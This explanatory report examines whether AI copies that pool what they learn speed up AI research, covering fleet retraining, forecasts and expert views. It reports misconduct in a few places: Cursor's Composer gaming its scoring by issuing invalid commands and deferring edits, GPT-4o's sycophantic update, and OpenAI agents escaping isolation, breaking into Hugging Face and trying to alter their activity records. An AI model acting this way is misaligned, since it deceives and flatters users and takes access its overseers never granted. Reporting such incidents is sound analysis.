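A developer can avoid much of the duplication by giving copies different problems. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes Agon, a research system that runs many projects at once. Each project passes through four stages, which produce an idea, a proposal, an experiment and a paper. At every stage, one agent does the work and another, which starts without the first agent's context, looks for flaws. A shared library of notes on the literature lets later stages reuse earlier reading. In three months, Agon went through thousands of rounds of research in more than ten fields. The agent that decides each project's next step ran for a month without human intervention.

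Agon shows that one system can keep many projects going, but a record of activity doesn't measure how much faster any field advanced. Separate projects can still duplicate existing research. Sun and colleagues warn of a "101st-paper trap", in which an agent reads a hundred papers and then has an idea that was already published in the 101st. A company trying to improve one AI model can also usefully work on only a limited number of unrelated problems.

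### Trammell's proposed test

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether those tools let more agents work usefully at once.

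Nobody appears to have run this test yet, though researchers have tried parts of it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs on a problem very close to Trammell's example. In each run, an agent tries to train a small language model to a set level of quality in as few steps as possible. The runs compare 18 AI models, not groups of different sizes. According to Prime Intellect, the agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the best result was 2,726.

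Tan and colleagues varied the number of agents on a similar problem, taken from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch, in which one agent keeps improving the code that trains a small model. Karpathy wants to extend it from one agent to a "research community", Fortune (2026) reports. Four separate agents got the same average result as one agent with the same total budget, and if the four worked at the same time, they needed only about a quarter as long. This comparison doesn't establish that the extra agents were useless or that working in parallel lost no progress, because single agents tended to stop improving well before their money ran out. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record when each group reaches a given result.

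*Agora* (2026) presents a shared record where AI agents and people can post experiments, including failed ones, and build on each other's work. Contributors to the record developed a new way to set a model's starting weights, but the paper says matched comparisons are still needed to show whether the record makes discovery more efficient.

### Estimating λ from teams of agents

A version of Trammell's test could estimate the parallelization exponent λ. Trammell warns that such a test has to separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A larger group uses up the easy improvements sooner, so its final score understates how much faster it worked. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a target and timing how long each group takes to reach it, since every group then faces the same difficulty. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, if every agent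 has its own chips, the time is

time to reach the target = constant ÷ N^λ

where N is the number of agents. Comparing two group sizes gives

λ = log(time for the smaller group ÷ time for the larger group) ÷ log(larger size ÷ smaller size)

To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would need control groups with the same agents, chips and budgets, but whose members can't see each other's findings. A control group counts as reaching the target when its first member does. The times in this table are invented.

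| | 10 agents | 20 agents | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sharing | 80 hours | 64 hours | 0.32 |
| With sharing | 60 hours | 40 hours | 0.58 |
| Speed-up from sharing | 1.33 times | 1.6 times | – |

Without sharing, doubling the number of agents makes the work 1.25 times as fast, so λ is log(1.25) ÷ log(2), or 0.32. With sharing, doubling makes the work 1.5 times as fast, so λ is 0.58. Sharing raises λ by 0.26 in this example. If sharing had instead made both groups 1.33 times as fast, the group of 20 would have taken 48 hours and λ would still be 0.32. That would be a one-time gain, like the jump that Trammell expects from the switch to AI researchers. Researchers can't distinguish a one-time gain from an increase in λ if they test only one group size.

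Even a clear increase in λ from sharing might not change a forecast. A λ of 0.58 would only bring AI copies up to about the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden already use for human researchers, who also share their findings. To show that copies lose less than people do, someone would have to give human teams of different sizes the same problem.

If the agents had to share a fixed number of chips, as they would in a software intelligence explosion, the test would measure λα instead of λ. If α were 0.5, doubling the number of skill-sharing agents in the example would cut the time from 60 hours to 49 instead of 40.

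The experiment by Park and colleagues has the right structure, with two group sizes and a control without sharing. If we treat the share of games finished as research speed, the exponent is 0.88 without sharing and 1.08 with it. But these aren't estimates of λ, because when success is rare, doubling the number of separate attempts nearly doubles the chance that one succeeds. The exponent will therefore be close to 1 even if the agents all do the same thing. It can exceed 1 for the same reason that five sharing agents did so well in the example with three insights.

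A reliable estimate would also take many runs. If a group's time typically varies by 20% from one run to the next, a single run with 10 agents and another with 20 would give λ with a standard error of about 0.4, too large to distinguish 0.32 from 0.58. Comparing 10 agents with 160 would reduce the error to about 0.1, but large groups need a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents used about 14,000 chip-hours in two weeks on some 10,000 training runs. If each of 160 agents had one chip for two weeks, one run of the experiment would use almost 54,000 chip-hours.

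## How companies now pass learning from one copy to the rest

Companies that run many copies of a model pass lessons between them, almost always through a central system. The developer collects records of the copies' work, selects some to train or edit a new version, tests it and sends it to every copy. This takes from minutes to about a year, depending on the method.

### Vehicle and robot fleets

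Vehicle fleets have worked this way for longer than chatbots. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company taught its cars to judge other vehicles' distance and speed from camera images. Engineers wrote 221 triggers, or rules for saving a clip, for example when the cameras and the radar disagreed. Customers' cars ran the new network in the background and sent back clips that set off a trigger. Tesla labeled the clips, retrained the network and sent it out again. It went through this loop seven times and collected about a million ten-second clips. Each car could record rare situations for the engineers, but no car learned by itself.

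Until an update reaches the whole fleet, one copy can repeat another's mistake, as two accidents in Phoenix showed. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, after misjudging how it would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo says it began installing a fix nine days later and finished updating the fleet after 32 days. A person who had seen the first collision would have learned from it faster than the second taxi did, but a month later every Waymo taxi had the fix, and most human drivers had never heard of the problem.

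Robots that share practice have faced similar delays. In an experiment Google researchers published in 2016, between 6 and 14 robot arms practiced picking up objects for about two months. The researchers pooled more than 800,000 attempts to train one network for all the arms, but updated it only four times while collecting the data.

### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has a much faster loop. It retrains its own model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into scores. It then uses the scores to update all the weights and runs the new version through a set of coding tests. If the tests show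 no serious decline, the new version replaces the old one.

This is the closest any product has publicly come to Steinhardt's picture of copies that pool what they learn from millions of conversations. Cursor uses real sessions because programmers are far harder to simulate than their computers. Because the cycle is short, most of the records come from the same version that is being trained, which avoids the problem of learning from an outdated model's attempts.

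The measured gains are small. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues say users' reactions are a noisy signal and that training needs large batches to make progress. Much of the copies' parallel experience therefore goes into making each update reliable.

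One update takes five hours, and a new skill may need many updates. If a skill needed 20, a number chosen only for illustration, users would wait about four days for the full benefit. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced the gains they measured.

The speed of the loop depends partly on how soon users react, which for Composer's edits is usually within an hour. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and users accept or ignore those suggestions within seconds. In 2025, the company reported that releasing a new version of Tab and collecting data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on Composer to become less frequent as agents take on longer jobs, but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

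A fast loop can also spread bad habits. Cursor at first discarded any record in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid low scores. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since the scoring didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was editing less, and Cursor changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because users complain when they don't get what they want. That is probably true of code that fails immediately, but less so of mistakes that take months to appear.

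Cursor still releases new models in the ordinary way alongside this method. It describes its Composer 2.5 model as a substantial improvement over Composer 2, and attributes the improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. Both versions started from the same open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

### What new model releases learn from use

Larger developers usually change their models' weights only when they release a new version. Under policies they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic may train on consumers' chats if users' settings allow it, but by default they don't train on business customers' data. Lessons from much professional work therefore never reach the next model.

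A chat that the developer can use still has to wait for training on new data to begin, and then for training and testing to finish. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), although developers can add newer data in shorter stages at the end. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 with training data up to July, so even its newest data was about two months old. Later data had to wait for a later model. A reasonable estimate for the delay by this route is two months to a year.

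Training on users' reactions can teach a model behavior that its developer doesn't want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI, one of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Users had rewarded the model for pleasing them, so the pooled feedback reflected what they liked rather than how OpenAI wanted the model to behave.

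### Released models that combine specialists

Some developers now train specialist models and combine them into a single released model. Cohere, a Canadian company, did this for its 2025 model Command A. Separate teams, which could work in parallel, trained specialists in six areas, including code, math, safety and long documents. Cohere merged the specialists by averaging their weights after an initial round of training, then trained specialists again with reinforcement learning and averaged those too. Cohere reported that merging alone didn't ensure that the model behaved as people wanted, so the company added a final stage of training, partly to smooth out flaws introduced by the merging.

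DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used distillation for its V3.2 model later that year. It trained specialist models in six domains, including math, programming and web search, from one base model, then used their answers to train the final model. DeepSeek reported that the final model at first did slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap. In that stage, it trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together to avoid catastrophic forgetting.

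DeepSeek also released a variant, Speciale, that it trained only on reasoning and allowed to write longer answers. It scored 96.0% on a 2025 math competition, compared with 93.1% for the general model, but couldn't use tools. The gap in scores may come more from the longer answers than from any loss caused by combining skills in the general model.

Developers have since used distillation with larger sets of specialists, such as the twelve behind Solar Open 2. These cases show that companies trust the techniques enough to use them in products. But the developers chose each specialty in advance and provided suitable training data. None of the specialists was a copy that had picked up an unexpected skill on the job. Such a skill would be harder to find, test and combine with others.

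### Shared files and product memory

Written instructions spread much faster than new weights. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Boris Cherny, who created the tool, wrote in January 2026 that the Claude Code team shares one such file and adds to it several times a week. When team members see Claude make a mistake, they add a line so that later sessions avoid it. A correction can reach every copy working on the project within minutes of someone approving it, and the team can delete it just as easily.

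Anthropic introduced a more organized version, Agent Skills, in October 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes programs, for one kind of task. The model loads only a short description of each skill until it needs the rest, so a company can offer its copies many skills without filling their context windows. People still write or approve many of these files, which slows sharing but catches some bad lessons. Shang and colleagues' experiment with an unfiltered skill library suggests that someone or something has to do this checking.

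Memory features let ChatGPT and Claude carry a user's preferences and past work into later sessions, but this information stays with that user or project. If a copy works out how to fix a fault for one customer, memory won't help a copy working for another. Transformer compares Claude to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. A user can ask for something to be remembered immediately. Anthropic's help pages have also described an automatic summary of past chats that updates about once a day.

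The table gives rough estimates of the sharing delay for each route.

| Route | Who benefits | Sharing delay |
|---|---|---|
| Product memory | Later sessions for the same user or project | Seconds to a day |
| Instruction and skill files | Copies working on one project or for one company | Minutes to days |
| Frequent retraining | All copies of the model | About five hours per update, probably days or weeks for a clear improvement |
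| Vehicle fleet updates | All vehicles with the software | Weeks to months |
| New model release | All copies of the new model | Two months to a year |

The faster routes mostly reach fewer copies. This is partly because a bad weight update affects everyone, so the developer has to check it more carefully than a new line in an instruction file that only one team uses.

### Where the time goes, and what would change inside a laboratory

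Privacy rules and customer contracts can delay sharing or prevent it altogether. They would matter much less in a laboratory whose AI researchers worked only on its own projects, because the laboratory would own the code, the experiment logs and the agents' records. It might still choose to keep some projects secret from most of its staff and agents.

Collecting enough data would probably not be a problem either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. If tokens cost $10 per million on average, that would be 60 million tokens. A thousand such researchers would generate about 12 billion tokens every five hours, in the same range as the billions that Cursor collects for each update. (The price and the number of researchers are assumptions, and much of the total would be text that agents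 had reread.)

Filtering out harmful feedback would also be easier inside a laboratory. A public product has to guard against malicious users, and Transformer notes that they could easily make a model racist if it updated whenever it received feedback. A laboratory's own researchers have little reason to do this, though misbehaving agents could still corrupt the records.

A programmer can tell within an hour whether an edit was useful, but a research idea can't be judged until its experiment is done, and the answer could take months if the idea also has to work on a larger model. Laboratories can therefore learn sooner about debugging and writing code than about which research directions are promising.

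Past work can supply some of these judgments. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic describes finding 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The company showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. This doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when the human had done badly. But the test shows that a laboratory has records of research decisions and can score them in hindsight. Similar records could also serve as training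 data for research taste.

Training would still take time, but a laboratory could improve an existing model in short stages instead of starting over. It could also use each version internally before the public release. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can put improved systems to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

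Safety testing is harder to skip, because agents inside a laboratory have access to its most sensitive systems. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it uses for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A company that retrained its models every five hours would miss 67 updates during such a pause. On August 7, early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. OpenAI's computing power for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

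Together, these changes might cut the sharing delay inside a laboratory to between several hours and a few days for skills whose results are quick to check. Lessons from long experiments seem more likely to take weeks or months.

### What laboratories disclose about automated research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Code is only part of research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

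By OpenAI's count, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day of human work in its research organization, up from less than one before June. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. Such polls are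 weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled depends on how one analyzes the data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. It also relies largely on tasks with clear answers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

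In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling would imply for researchers' productivity. Better models come from both better software and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiments matter equally for software, labor has to become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the software speedup. Improvements also get harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labor by about ten, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

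Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes, rather than having a team of ten. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with λ at 0.6, a company would need about 46 times as many researchers to match the effect of making each one ten times as fast. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays are far below that. If Anthropic's ratio is similar, most of a tenfold gain would have to come from how fast and how well the agents work, rather than from how many there are.

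The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. Agents that learned from one another wouldn't remove this bottleneck unless people trusted them enough to review less of their work.

None of these figures measures how much agents learn from each other's work. Anthropic's three proposed measures cover AI's share of research, human oversight of agents, and the use of computing power. Its main published example of sharing is still the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which nine agents posted findings to a forum. OpenAI gives some indirect evidence that agents now pass on knowledge that people used to get from colleagues. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents,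 and one team stopped holding them.

Agents have also shared information when their developer didn't want them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. To prevent this, a laboratory may have to restrict what its agents can send one another. That would also slow useful sharing, unless the laboratory gives them an approved channel it can monitor.

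## What forecasters and AI researchers expect

No AI company has published a measure of how much its agents gain by learning from one another, so forecasters who want to account for this gain have to rely on judgment. Several forecasters think it could matter a great deal, but they mostly leave it out of their numerical forecasts.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of one possible future in which AI copies share what they learn throughout. It draws on trends, war games and comments from experts. Early in 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps training its model, updating the weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. By March it is running 200,000 copies of a successor, which together can do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.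 It also trains copies to cooperate by giving a thousand of them a joint research problem and scoring the result.

All this labor makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because computing power is scarce and each extra coder adds less than the last. The story gives no estimate of how much slower progress would be without the daily updates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on measures they could quantify, and they later raised this to about 75%. Those figures measure overall progress, so they can't show whether sharing contributes as much as the story implies.

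The AI Futures Model has no variable for shared learning, but its developers don't take its output at face value. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo each explain how they adjust the results for things the model omits, and an allowance for pooled learning would naturally go here. Lifland made these changes:

| | Model's result | After Lifland's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
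| Median date for AI that can take over all coding | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Chance that superintelligence follows within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance that it follows within three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland chose a later date mainly because the model might contain mistakes and AI companies might run short of data. He made takeoff faster mainly because AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and because companies could shift to research that needs less computing power. Pooled learning isn't among these main reasons. The closest is the worry about data, but the experience of many working copies would be a new source of data, which is a reason to move the date earlier.

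Kokotajlo mentioned learning from the whole fleet of deployed agents, but he set his dates a year later than the model's, partly out of caution. His adjustment to takeoff speed was similar to Lifland's, and he didn't say how much of it, if any, came from this kind of learning.

Over the next eleven months, the forecasts moved by years for other reasons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and shortened their forecasts slightly. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive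 settings, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

Extrapolations of several recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI does, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. The AI Futures Model gave February 2027 when limited to the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure.

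Such extrapolations already include the effect of any sharing at Anthropic, because it is part of the speed that METR measured. But they can't account for a future change in how copies learn. If a laboratory found a reliable way to train its agents' daily experience into the weights, progress could be faster than all these forecasts.

### Patel on copies that learn every job

Patel's essay on automated firms described what companies could do with copies that share everything. A few months later, on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that AI would take longer to transform the economy than many people in the field expected, because models can't learn on the job. He thought managers at large companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because the managers were stuffy.

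Patel expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities once models could learn continually. Copies of a model would learn different jobs across the economy and combine their lessons, so that one model would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a model might soon amount to a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its algorithms. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said continual learning was their only serious disagreement. He expected the intelligence explosion in 2028, while Patel gave a 50% chance that AI could do someone's taxes from start to finish by the end of that year.

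In a later essay, Patel described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argued that nobody has to build a new training process for a human worker every time a laboratory prepares its slides differently. He had also become more cautious about the benefit of adding more AIs, expecting the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less. This fits the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which other agents' lessons stopped helping once agents had enough experience of their own.

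Models might also learn on the job in a way that makes sharing harder. A person might read or think about 40,000 tokens a day, or 44 million in three years. If context windows grew from the current one million tokens to 44 million, a copy could hold three years of work in its context without any change to its weights. That could make it a very good employee. But its experience would stay in its own context, and the developer would still need a way to combine it with what other copies had learned.

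Patel (November 2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. He thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because a company can use a training method that works even if no one understands why.

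Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still isn't convinced that models can learn on the job. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He now expects AI systems that are good mainly at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce more general systems that way. In 2025, he described pooled learning as a possible cause of very rapid gains. In the newer account, automated research starts the gains and leads to better learning. Pooled learning could then speed up the later part of takeoff without being needed to start it.

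Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure, which requires costly data. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he helped run, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in models' initial training since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and artificial text. Machine learning researchers can filter data and generate text without expertise in other fields, so on this evidence they could keep improving models without lessons from a million other jobs.

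### Erdil's longer forecast

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil attributed the difference to disagreement about a software intelligence explosion. He doubts that AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and he thinks there is too little evidence so far to give the idea much credence. Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear once automated research speeds up.

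Erdil helped develop Patel's essay on automated firms, so he has considered what copies might share. A forecaster can expect large benefits from shared learning and still forecast long timelines, because most of the benefits in that essay begin only when AI can do the work of a whole company. Pooled experience does affect one of Erdil's premises, though, because real-world data wouldn't stay fixed if thousands of agents were running experiments and recording the results. But in a software intelligence explosion, those experiments would all have to run on the same limited supply of chips.

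Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a position between the two. It argues that running out of human data might make every step of progress take 50% longer, but progress would still accelerate. Successive steps that would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months would instead take 18, 13.5 and 10.5. By the same reasoning, if pooled experience ended the shortage, every step would be a third shorter, but this wouldn't make progress accelerate unless progress was already going to.

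### Whether retraining can replace learning on the job

After an interview with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, people argued online about whether AI needs continual learning at all. One commenter argued that humanity advanced over thousands of years because each generation taught the next, which then started from a better position, and not because individuals kept learning throughout their lives. The commenter said AI companies can do the same. A million copies of a future model, "Opus 9", could each gather a week of experience, and the company could use all of it, about 19,000 years in total, to train Opus 10 a month later.

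Byrnes replied that experience alone isn't enough. If a model trains on its own writing, it learns nothing new and may get worse. It would be better to have the model think for a long time and then train only on its conclusions, which Byrnes thought might work a little at first. But some conclusions would be wrong, and training would make the model confident in them, leading to further mistakes. He doubted that a model could invent whole fields this way, as human mathematicians did long before computers could check their proofs.

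Another participant worked out that the simplest version of this training changes nothing. If a model gives one word a 60% chance of coming next and another word 40%, a large sample of its writing will contain the two words in those proportions, so training on the sample leaves the probabilities where they were. Byrnes agreed, but pointed out that training does change the model if it favors its likelier choices when it writes, as developers often have it do. If the software squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the first word appears 69% of the time. After the model trains on that text and writes again in the same way, the figure is 84%, and after another round it is 96%. The model becomes more certain each round without learning anything about the world.

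The other side's best answer is that, besides producing text, working copies run experiments, gather data and have people review their work, and the results contain information the model didn't have before. A company also wouldn't train the next model on raw records. The commenter compared that to giving a middle schooler the lab notebooks of a million graduate students, when a student is better helped by the papers, textbooks and problem sets that people later make from such notes.

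The experiments on shared lessons support both sides. Mistakes multiplied in an unfiltered skill library, as Byrnes would expect, but the library kept improving when researchers tested each skill before adding it. So retraining on collected experience probably works where results are easy to check, and Byrnes's objection is strongest where they aren't. Recent progress in mathematics fits this pattern. AI has solved famous problems, but Patel quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence so far that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of study.

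The two sides were also partly talking about different things. Successive models may build up a lot of knowledge, but a copy that has to learn to work with a biologist's slides today gets no help from a model released next month. That delay matters less for research inside one AI company, because its copies all work with the same code and similar experiments. A lesson from one copy is therefore more likely to be useful to the others, even a month later.

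### What AI researchers said in interviews

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked a wider group about automated research. They invited 182 people, whom they found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

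Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. People at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants named computing power most often as a limit, in 11 interviews, and data came up in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

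Sharing among copies might ease all of these limits, but Field and colleagues didn't ask about it. Their question list mentions copying only once, in an optional item about a treaty to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves. They report no findings on sharing, even though they recruited some participants through a workshop on continual learning.

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies with models that can do AI research to keep those models for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. If the first group is right, the most capable copies will get a lot of practice at AI research and little at other work, unlike the model Patel describes, which learns every job in the world.

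The study doesn't mention sharing, but this isn't evidence that researchers think it's unimportant. People in open-ended interviews mostly talk about what the interviewer raises, and some participants may have taken sharing for granted when they imagined automated research. The sample wasn't random, and one person developed the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews took place before most of the speed-up that METR measured, so some participants have probably changed their minds.

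Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR's report was the biggest influence on the new forecast by Lifland and colleagues, and Patel cites it as well, so their forecasts aren't independent. They are also unstable. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for automated coding was mid-2032. Less than a year later, he expected AI to pass a harder milestone, replacing the best human researchers, in 2027. Adding or removing an allowance for shared learning might change a forecast by less than that revision did.

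Expert opinion is more useful for showing what people disagree about. Patel and Kokotajlo disagreed in 2025 about when models would learn continually, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware. To learn what experts think of sharing itself, someone would have to ask them to estimate λ for human researchers, isolated copies and copies that share what they learn, and to say how each value would change their takeoff forecasts. The survey would also need a careful definition of λ, since forecasters may mean different things by it.
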